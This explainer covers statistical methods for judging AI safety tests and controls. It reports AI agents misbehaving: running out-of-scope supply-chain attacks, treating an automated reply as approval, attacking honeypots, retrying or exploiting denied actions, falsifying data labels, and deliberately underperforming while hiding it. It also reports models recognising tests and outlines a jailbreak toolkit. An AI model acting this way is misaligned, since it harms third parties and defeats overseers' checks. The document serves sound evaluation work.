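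Safety tests often have more than two levels. Runs belong to prompts, prompts belong to groups such as fraud or hacking, and each group has results for several models and settings. AISI's *Blog* presents HiBayES as a statistical framework for evaluations structured this way. Optstop also uses a hierarchical model to account for some prompts having stopped earlier than others.

These models can underestimate how often a prompt fails. In the example, a prompt that failed in all five of its runs gets an estimate of 58%, which is far too low if it always fails. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts next to the estimates. Five prompts also provide little information about how failure probabilities vary, so the result depends heavily on the distribution that the researchers assumed.

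### Judge errors that look like a change in safety

False alarms inflate incidence more in rounds with more runs per prompt. With 20 runs per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe runs will mark 9.5% of harmless prompts as failing.

The judge's false positives also distort comparisons between rounds with the same number of runs per prompt. Suppose a control reduces the share of prompts that fail at least once in 20 runs from 20% to 5%, and the judge catches every failing prompt but wrongly flags 0.5% of safe runs. The reported share will fall from 27.6% to 14.1%, a reduction of about half, although the control removed three quarters of the failing prompts.

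Errors distort a comparison more when they affect one system more than the other. OpenAI found this in a coding test in which a monitoring model had to spot cheating. The monitor raised more false alarms on Sol than on Astra because Sol's written reasoning included shortcuts that it had tried and then undone. Astra therefore scored better on how easy it was to monitor, but OpenAI concluded that the difference was not a real improvement. In another test, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed the user's approval. The testers would have to make the criterion more precise to settle that kind of disagreement, because more careful reading wouldn't be enough.

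A control can change how often the judge mislabels answers. If it makes a model explain its refusals at length, the explanations may mention the dangerous material, and the judge may flag them as harmful. If it makes the model's harmful answers shorter and vaguer, the judge may miss more of them.

To measure both kinds of error, a person has to read runs that the judge flagged and runs that it passed. Consider a round of 100 prompts with 20 runs each, in which the judge flags 60 of the 2,000 runs:

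1. The person reads all 60 flagged runs and confirms 45 of them as failures.
2. The person reads 200 runs chosen at random from the 1,940 that the judge passed, and finds two failures. That suggests about 19 missed failures among all 1,940.
3. The estimated total is 45 plus 19, or 64 failed runs. The corrected rate is 3.2%, compared with the judge's 3.0%.

The two rates are close because the false alarms and the missed failures nearly cancel out. The correction is very uncertain, though, because two failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. The judge may therefore have missed as few as two failures or as many as 69. Extra reading time should go to the runs that the judge passed, even though most of them will contain no failure.

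Correcting incidence takes less reading of flagged runs and more of passed runs. The reader needs to find only one real failure among a prompt's flagged runs to confirm that the prompt fails. If there are none, the prompt comes off the list. Missed failures are harder to correct for, because a random sample of passed runs estimates how often failures were missed but doesn't identify the other prompts that failed. Testers should audit the rounds with and without the control separately, and the reader shouldn't know which round a run came from.

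### New versions of the model or the test

OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with those in its latest ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and evaluations change. When it compares Astra with older models, it gives new results for the older models in the same table. These may differ from the results it published at launch, since they may come from later versions of those models.

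A published score can also change without any change to the model. Nineteen days after releasing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the results on a set of health tests because it had set up the tests incorrectly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

If the test has changed, the best remedy is to rerun the old system on the new test. The difference between the old system's two scores shows how much the new test changed its results, although the effect may not be the same for a system with the control. If the old system is no longer available, testers can at least have the new judge relabel the stored transcripts. This removes the effect of changing the judge, but not of changing the tools, prompts or settings.

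### Budgets and discarded runs

An agent with more time has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. If it has a 1% chance of failing in each block of ten turns, 4.9% of runs will fail with a limit of 50 turns and 18.2% with a limit of 200. AISI has found that tests with fixed budgets can underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones, so a low failure rate may partly reflect a tight budget.

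Giving both sets of runs the same turn limit doesn't always make them comparable. A control that makes an agent ask for approval uses up turns, which leaves fewer for the rest of the task. Some of the apparent safety gain may then come from runs that ended before the task was finished. Testers can check for this by reporting how many runs in each condition reached the limit and how many completed the task.

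Leaving out runs that broke down can also change the result, though sometimes only slightly. AISI tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if the unfinished run is left out and 92% if it is counted as a failure.

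The starting position could matter much more for later comparisons. A setup error gave the models more access to the network's internal systems than AISI intended. AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting positions inside and outside the network. If a future model scores lower when it starts outside the network, that won't show that it is less capable.

Discarded runs matter most when the control affects which runs finish. In an invented test, 10 of 100 runs fail without a filter. With the filter, 15 of 100 runs time out and 4 of the other 85 fail. Leaving out the timeouts gives a failure rate of 4.7%. Counting them as safe gives 4%, and counting them as failures gives 19%, which is worse than the 10% without the filter. Testers should repeat the lost runs where possible. Otherwise, they should publish the lowest and highest possible failure rates and explain why the runs were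 lost.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Some attack tests send one message and judge the answer, while others let the attacker respond to refusals over several turns. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two methods on 15 models from five companies, making 2,006 single-turn attempts on each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

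| Model | Successful attacks, single-turn | Successful attacks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

The two methods also ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate of all 15, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn attacks against all three of Amazon's Nova models, and for Nova Lite the success rate was 34.74 percentage points lower. An attacker who could send the single-turn prompts first and then continue the conversation should succeed at least as often as one who had to stop after the first message. The lower rates suggest that the two sets contained different attacks or goals, so the difference in success rates reflects more than the effect of extra turns. To isolate that effect,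 testers would have to start both methods from the same requests.

Clustering makes the multi-turn figures less precise than they look. The 6,986 attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 in each. Each model averaged 466 attacks across 97 conversations. If the attacks were independent, the 95% margin on GPT-5.4's rate would be about 4 percentage points. If the correlation $\rho$ between attacks in the same conversation were 0.5, the margin would be nearly 7 points. Clustering hardly affects the largest gaps in the table, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

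The settings of a single model can matter as much as the choice of model. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off, under otherwise identical conditions. A developer who added a filter and turned on reasoning at the same time could easily credit the filter with a change caused by the setting. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, so none of these rates describes what customers would see.

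### When the model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. For example, a model might fail in 10% of the runs it believes are real use and in 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a tenth of the runs as tests, its measured failure rate is 9.1%. A newer model with the same two failure rates that recognizes half of the runs as tests would have a measured rate of 5.5%, so it would look much safer even though it fails just as often when it believes the use is real.

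In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, a slightly larger gap than the 53% in the full comparison. Openly stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's advantage. However, the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and Astra generally writes shorter reasoning than Sol.

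Awareness also depends on settings such as reasoning effort. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed it in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for testing.

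Testers can also measure how realistic a simulation is. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When Astra had produced the simulated transcript, the judge picked that one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A before-and-after comparison needs this check both with and without the control, because a control such as an added safety instruction could make a scenario look more like a test.

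### Two figures for Astra's simulated attacks

AISI tested whether Astra would attack software outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people use. An agent attempted this during AISI's real incident in July. Other models simulated every tool and website, so nobody outside the test was at risk.

In the system card, OpenAI reports out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12.0%. In a second result, which AISI published on 28 September, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

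The gap between 12.0% and 29.2% is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI ran each scenario five times for the later result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) describes a similar AISI evaluation that used 100 scenarios. The same number here would give 500 runs, which fits the sample sizes in the system card. If both results came from tests of that size, and all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, each test would count as only 100 independent runs. Even then, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 time in 300.

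The counting rule doesn't obviously explain it either. OpenAI's summary refers to a range of malicious actions, while the later figure counts only completed attacks, a stricter rule that should have made it lower.

AISI had made the simulation more realistic after earlier testing, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Among other changes, AISI gave the auditor, the model that ran the simulation, more turns than usual so that it could go back and fix its mistakes. These changes may well account for much of the rise, but measuring their effect would require running both versions of the simulation on the same model. If greater realism raised the rate, that would be evidence against the hopeful idea that Astra attacks only when it can tell that its targets are fake. AISI still considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation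 of its results.

Readers can make two comparisons with more confidence because each uses results reported together. The first is between models, where Astra's 29.2% is between four and five times Sol's 6.3%. Comparing Sol's 6.3% with the 12.0% for Astra in the system card would instead give a ratio of about two.

The second is a before-and-after comparison of an instruction. AISI rewrote the exercise's scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, and the number of samples with out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 (12.0%) to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Whether the remaining two samples came from the same scenario matters for fixing the behaviour, but hardly matters for judging whether the instruction worked.

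All three models had the same setup, but one part of it affected only Astra, which complicates the comparison between them. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. Astra's rate might have been much lower if the reply had refused permission. AISI also switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, so 29.2% isn't a forecast for the public product.

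### A short test for comparing two figures

Before treating the gap between two figures as the effect of a control, a reader can ask:

1. Do both figures use the same measure and the same definition of failure?
2. Did every prompt get the same number of runs in both rounds, with no stopping rule that depended on the results? If only the fixed numbers differ, restate incidence at a common number of runs.
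3. Did both rounds use the same prompts? If not, the margin of error has to treat prompts, not runs, as the independent units.
4. Did the same judge label both rounds, and did a person check its errors in each?
5. Were the model version, tools, budget, starting position and other safeguards the same?
6. Does the conclusion hold whether the discarded runs count as failures or as safe?
7. Did the model show signs of recognizing the test about equally often in both rounds?

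If the answer to the first or fifth question is no, someone usually has to run the test again. Until then, it is better to report the two figures separately, each with its conditions, than to calculate a percentage change.

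## What zero observed failures shows

When a test round with a control produces no failures, the true failure rate may still be above 0%, because a test of limited length can miss rare failures. Testers can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a round. This calculation doesn't show whether the control caused the result, and judging that requires looking at the prompts, the judge and the test conditions as well as the number of runs.

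### The upper bound and the rule of three

If every run has the same failure probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that all $N$ runs pass is $(1-p)^N$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean round would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/N}$$

Taking the natural logarithm of the first equation gives $N\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is approximately $3/N$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

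| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, so it is conservative. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6. Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper limit is about $3.7/N$. Two testers can therefore publish different bounds for the same round with no failures.

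A bound of 0.3% means that a system with any higher failure rate would have failed at least once in 1,000 runs more than 95% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of how often the system fails.

### 100 prompts with ten runs each

Suppose testers run 100 prompts ten times each with the control and see no failures. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate per run would be about 0.3%. But runs of the same prompt tend to have similar results, so the testers could instead count each prompt once. The upper bound on the share of similar prompts that would fail at least once in ten runs is then about 3%.

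The second claim is usually safer because the 3% bound allows for the chance that the sample missed the prompts that fail. If 2% of all the prompts the testers could have chosen fail every time and the rest never fail, the run-level failure rate is 2%, nearly seven times the 0.3% bound. A random sample of 100 prompts would still have a 13% chance of containing none of the failing prompts, and the testers would then see no failures even with 1,000 runs of each prompt.

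The 3% limit on the chance that a prompt fails within ten runs is also a limit on the run-level rate, because a prompt is at least as likely to fail within ten runs as in one. This holds however unevenly failures are spread. The 0.3% figure is right if all prompts are equally likely to fail. It is also right for unequal prompts if the developer makes a claim only about the average of these 100 prompts and each prompt's runs are independent.

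With the same budget, the testers could have run 1,000 different prompts once each. That would have given a bound of 0.3% without assuming anything about how alike the prompts are, but the testers would have learned almost nothing about any single prompt.

The 3% applies only to ten runs per prompt. The original test can't rule out that every prompt fails 0.3% of the time, in which case about 36% of them would fail at least once in 150 runs. For any one prompt, a failure probability as high as 26% is still plausible after ten runs without a failure.

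As with the intervals described earlier, neither bound applies to prompts unlike those in the sample. If all 100 prompts are office tasks in English, observing no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate for tasks in Korean or for a request that an attacker has spent a week refining.

### From "no failures" to "the control works"

The inference from a clean round to an effective control has four premises:

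1. The prompts could make the system fail without the control.
2. The judge would have caught a failure.
3. The system behaved in the test as it would in use.
4. The testers made enough runs for a failure rate that matters to show up.

To check the first premise, testers need a round without the control. If the system failed in 1% of those runs, a useless control would still produce 100 runs in a row without a failure 37% of the time. If it failed in 5%, that chance would be 0.6%. As a rough guide based on the rule of three, a round with no failures is convincing if testers would have expected at least three with a useless control.

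In OpenAI's test of its confirmation policy, neither Sol nor Astra took any destructive actions with the policy in place. Without the policy, Sol's rate was 2.9%, so its zero is some evidence that the policy helped. Astra's rate was already zero without the policy, so its result can't show that the policy had any effect.

A much stronger example comes from Apollo Research's simulated research task, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. At the original rate, about 34 failures would be expected, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The upper bound on the failure rate with the explanation is 0.015%, but it applies only to this task.

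The second premise fails if the judge misses too much. If the judge catches a share $s$ of failures, the bound rises from $3/N$ to roughly $3/(sN)$. The judge used by Broadwater and Broadwater caught 76% of the failures that a human found, which would raise a bound of 0.3% to 0.39%. That is a small correction, but some failures are much harder to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on coding tasks deliberately and hide it, the first layer of its production monitor flagged 2.1% of these cases. If a judge caught that share of failures, a true failure rate of 14% would still be plausible after 1,000 runs with no observed failures.

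Testers can measure the catch rate by giving the judge runs they know are failures. OpenAI used such synthetic tests to check its monitor's highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. In the simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at that level. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the flag rate would be about one in 18,000. But the result doesn't show an improvement, because the older model had no flags either. The monitor could also have missed a plan that left no trace in the model's reasoning or actions.

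The third premise is the hardest to establish, since models sometimes recognize tests. OpenAI had a monitoring model read the reasoning in runs that its graders had passed and mark cases where thoughts about grading or oversight seemed to lead to the good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the marks are interpretations of the written reasoning and can't prove what caused the behaviour. Testers can still use them to see how much a clean result depends on suspect runs. If half of 1,000 clean runs are suspect, the other 500 support a bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. That bound describes behaviour when the model doesn't recognize a test only if its reasoning shows when it does.

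The number of test runs needed depends on how the system will be used. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a company that runs an agent a million times a month could have 3,000 failures in that time. For a severe failure, it might want to rule out a rate of one in a million, which would take about three million test runs without a failure, more than most tests of agents could include.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that failures became rare when the control was in place. We can attribute that change to the control if nothing else changed.

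### OpenAI's zero results for Astra

Two of the most striking results in OpenAI's system card for Astra are zeros, both from tests at maximum reasoning effort without the product's surrounding safeguards.

The first test used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. In each problem, the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. This *honeypot* was tempting because reaching it took about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

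In the second test, each run began just after Codex's reviewing model had denied an action. The agent could stop or look for a safer alternative. It failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weakness in the reviewer's setup. Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, and exploited a weakness in 0.3% of runs. Astra never tried to get around the denial in this test.

OpenAI reports both results as percentages without giving the number of tasks or runs, so readers can't calculate the actual bounds. But the percentages do imply minimum numbers of runs. Astra's 1.3% rate of legitimate solutions requires at least 75 runs, and 75 independent runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 3.9%. Sol's 0.3% in the second test requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had the same number, its bound would be about 1%. These bounds would be lower if the tests were larger, and higher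 if the runs were concentrated on a few tasks.

The models clearly differ. An agent that attacked the honeypot 55.4% of the time would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing just ten independent runs without an attack. Sol's failures also show that the tasks could provoke the behaviour. The judge is unlikely to have missed many honeypot attacks, because when OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor with access to the agent's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack.

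We can be much less certain that the zeros extend to other situations. The honeypot test had only two planted services. If we treat each as one independent example of infrastructure that an agent shouldn't attack, the upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. This calculation is deliberately harsh, but more runs against the same two services wouldn't lower the bound.

OpenAI added caveats of this kind on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card. The revised text says that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the absence of failures alongside the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also says the honeypot result provides limited evidence about other tasks. The caveats are justified because Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 12.0% of samples in AISI's simulated exercise.

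The revision also says that OpenAI built the test of denied actions after Astra's training had finished. OpenAI developed the honeypot test after a July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Difficult ExploitGym problems were central to that incident. Although its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, OpenAI says that it didn't build training environments to target the honeypot test. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to pass these tests.

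On 22 September, OpenAI published results for slightly updated versions of the models. Sol attacked the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and tried to get round the reviewer in 7.3% of runs. Astra again had no failures in either test. GPT-6 Luna, a model of the same generation, did try to get round the reviewer, so the test could still provoke failures in newer models.

### A null result stated as a search cost

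When the prompts are attacks, zero observed failures can also be stated as the effort an attacker would need to find an attack that works. FAR.AI did this in the leaderboard it launched in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text, that combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together on each of four models.

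They counted a combination as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
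| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what an attacker using the toolkit would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists, rather than what FAR.AI spent. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, probably no more than about 0.3% of all combinations work, so an attacker would need at least 334 tries on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of a try gives the minimum cost. FAR.AI's own calculation also corrects for redundant candidates.

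The price of finding a jailbreak is useful for comparing how well models resist the same attacker, but it isn't a probability of harm. It doesn't measure how likely a jailbreak is to exist, how many people will look for one or how often ordinary use will produce a dangerous answer. It also changes with the attacker's skill and the price of running the model. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without paying to find it.

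If the random search sampled all 100 million combinations evenly, the 0.3% bound on the share that work still allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert attacks make the zero-failure results more convincing, because 77% of those attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok and 46% on Gemini. But the experts chose them deliberately, so they shouldn't be added to the random sample to get a bound of 3 in 1,500.

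A clean result also depends on the threshold, since a model could give harmful answers to 70% of the requests in every area and still have no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the clean results are not a certificate of safety. Such results can be narrow. Sol had a clean result here, but the same model attacked OpenAI's honeypot more than half the time.

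### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three uses only the fact that no run failed. Researchers can sometimes learn more by measuring how close the system came to failing. A model that refuses a request still assigns some probability to the harmful answer. Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate that probability without waiting for the answer to appear.

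*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses such measurements to predict the highest failure probability among many more prompts than the researchers tested. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as failure becomes more likely.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
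4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

The straight line comes from assuming that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, an extreme-value distribution. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability $p$ of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore reduces $-\ln p$ by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold step also reduces it by a third, the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a failure probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

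The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, that share was 86%. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

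Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

The test prompts have to represent later ones, so the method doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It also relies on only ten scores, which can vary a lot from one test set to another. It can't start from a table that contains only zeros. In the Haiku test, when fewer than ten prompts had produced a harmful answer in 100 samples, the researchers increased the number of samples to 500.

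A later method can estimate some of those small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes. They sample answers from that version and give each harmful answer a weight, to correct for the fact that the original model would have written it less often. With $k$ sampled answers $x_i$, the estimate is

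$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe version was 4,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimated failure probability is then $200/4{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of 500 answers at that rate would find no failures 95% of the time.

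Angell and colleagues tested this technique, called *importance sampling*, on five small open models and compared the results with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples will often contain no failures at such rates.

The technique needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it on a commercial system. It also works poorly if the unsafe version rarely writes the kinds of harmful answers the original would give. The researchers found that even harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a very low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about a paraphrase of it.

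## Recording the failures that remain when a control is judged effective

Most controls leave some prompts still failing, so someone has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. Reports on these decisions often merge three statements: that the control reduced failures, that the remaining failures are within a limit, and that someone has accepted them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that accompanied Astra's release, reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. It reports this reduction without giving the number of flags or a limit to compare it with. Readers can infer only from the model's release that somebody accepted the remaining failures.

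### Reduction, tolerance and acceptance

A claim of *reduction* needs a matched comparison and a margin of error. A claim of *tolerance* needs a limit that the developer wrote down before seeing the results, because it is easy to choose a limit that known results already meet. The limit has to specify the measure and the number of runs per prompt, and the developer should compare it with the upper end of the interval, not just the estimate. *Acceptance* is a decision rather than a test result, so the evidence for it is a record of who made it, when and why, and the conditions under which it lapses.

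Each statement can be true without the others. OpenAI's confirmation policy more than halved Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes, but the remaining 8.0% would exceed a limit of 5%. Astra might well meet a limit on destructive actions, although its rate was already zero without the policy. A manager may accept a system that exceeds its limit, for instance for a two-week trial with ten users.

The average failure rate can meet its limit even when one prompt fails in an unacceptable way. In the earlier example of 200 prompts with ten runs each, 15 prompts still failed with the control. Suppose one of them failed five times, five failed twice and nine failed once, for a total of 24 failed runs out of 2,000, or 1.2%. With prompts as the independent units, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.9%, so the system just meets a limit of 2%.

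But in the five failed runs of the worst prompt, the agent paid money into a bank account that nobody had checked. In the other 19, it sent a routine email without approval. A company with 10,000 similar requests a month should expect about 120 failed runs, and about 25 of them would be payments into unchecked accounts. In the 1.2% failure rate, each of those payments has the same weight as an email.

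Separate limits for each level of severity solve part of this problem. For the most severe failures, a developer can also require a decision about every confirmed case, whatever the overall rate. This is more practical than a limit of zero, because no finite test can show that a system never fails in these ways. The developer can still release the system after one bad run, but only after someone has considered that run.

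### How auditors handle imperfect controls

Financial auditors have long had rules for controls that work most of the time. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 2315*, an auditor who tests a control on a sample first chooses a *tolerable rate* of deviations. A deviation is a case where staff didn't apply the control as prescribed, such as a payment without the required signature. The auditor might choose 5% or less when relying heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other evidence is available.

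The standard includes an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. The control can pass if the auditor finds no deviations, but it may have to fail if the auditor finds two or more, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. By the binomial formula, if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations 4.6% of the time and two or fewer 42% of the time, so two deviations are weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but at a true rate of 5%, one or fewer would occur 19% of the time, which is more than the 5% to 10% risk that the PCAOB suggests an auditor might allow.

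Even when the deviation rate is within the tolerable rate, the auditor must consider the nature and cause of each deviation, such as whether it came from carelessness, came from a misunderstanding or was deliberate. When auditors test account balances, they also examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk. An AI tester could do the same with prompts that involve large payments or permanent deletion.

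Companies that process data for others often give their customers a service organization control (SOC) report, in which an outside auditor assesses the company's controls. Auditors use samples for these reports too, and the audit firm Linford & Co lists the tolerable rate of deviation among the three main things they consider. In a report that covers how controls worked over a period, the auditor lists each test and its result. If 2 of 25 former employees kept their accounts too long, the auditor lists that exception even when the overall opinion is favourable. A customer who depends on that control can then take precautions.

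### Security findings and plans of action

US government security assessors use a simpler scale from NIST, which has only two findings for a security control, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri (2024) explain in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* that the second can mean either that something may be wrong or that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. Auditors likewise don't treat missing evidence as a pass, and ordinarily count an item they can't test as a deviation.

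Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, an assessment should lead to repairs and to a *plan of action and milestones*, a list of known weaknesses with steps for fixing them. In its handbook on these plans, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US health insurance agency, tells staff to record a severity, a root cause, a responsible person and dated steps for each weakness. Staff have 15 days from the day a weakness is identified to deal with a critical one, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one.

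Once CMS has reported a weakness, the team can't change the original completion date. If the team misses that date, the status changes to "Delayed", and the team must add a justification and a new estimate. In rare cases, a senior official can accept the risk instead, and CMS reviews that decision at least once a year. When a weakness comes from a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers), the testers close the entry after a retest, so the people who made the repair don't decide whether it worked.

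### What carries over to AI systems

AI developers can use much of this unchanged. They can set the limit first, list exceptions even when the verdict is favourable, give each exception an owner and a date, and have someone outside the repair team close the exception. When two controls affect a risk only in combination, the PCAOB tells auditors to evaluate them as a single procedure. An AI developer could likewise apply the limit on unapproved payments to the agent's instruction and the software's approval step together, while recording failures of the instruction separately so that engineers can repair it.

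Retesting is the main part of software security practice that doesn't carry over to AI agents. One retest usually shows whether a missing software patch has been installed, but an agent that fails half the time has an even chance of passing one retest without any repair.

Auditors also sample differently, giving every transaction a chance of selection so that they can apply the result to all the transactions. Sixty requests drawn at random from a month of an agent's traffic would meet this requirement, but safety test sets usually consist of deliberately hard cases, so a developer can't simply adopt an auditor's 5% limit.

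Finally, an acceptance should lapse whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. A yearly review may be enough for an office procedure that seldom changes, but AI developers may replace a model several times in a year.

### An exception record

An *exception record* is a written entry for one residual failure, a failure that testers observed with the control in place. The following record is for the invoice prompt from the 200-prompt example.

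| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt identifier | P-087, version 2. A supplier's email gives new bank details and calls an overdue invoice urgent. The user asks the agent to deal with it. |
| Failure | The agent pays without asking the user for approval. |
| Configuration | Model version of 2 March, approval instruction version 3, temperature 1.0, simulated bank, software approval step off |
| Without the control | 9 of 10 runs failed |
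| With the control | 5 of 10 runs failed, with 6 unapproved payments |
| Severity | High: the company may not recover the money |
| Judge and human check | A program checked the payment log. A person read all 10 runs with the control and agreed with every label. |
| Suspected cause | The agent treats "urgent" as permission. Without that word, 1 of 10 runs failed. |
| Other controls | The software approval step held all 6 payments when testers replayed them. |
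| Decision and owner | The head of finance accepts use until 1 June, only with the approval step on. The lead agent engineer owns the repair. |
| Retest date | 1 April, or after any change to the model, instruction or payment tool, whichever comes first |
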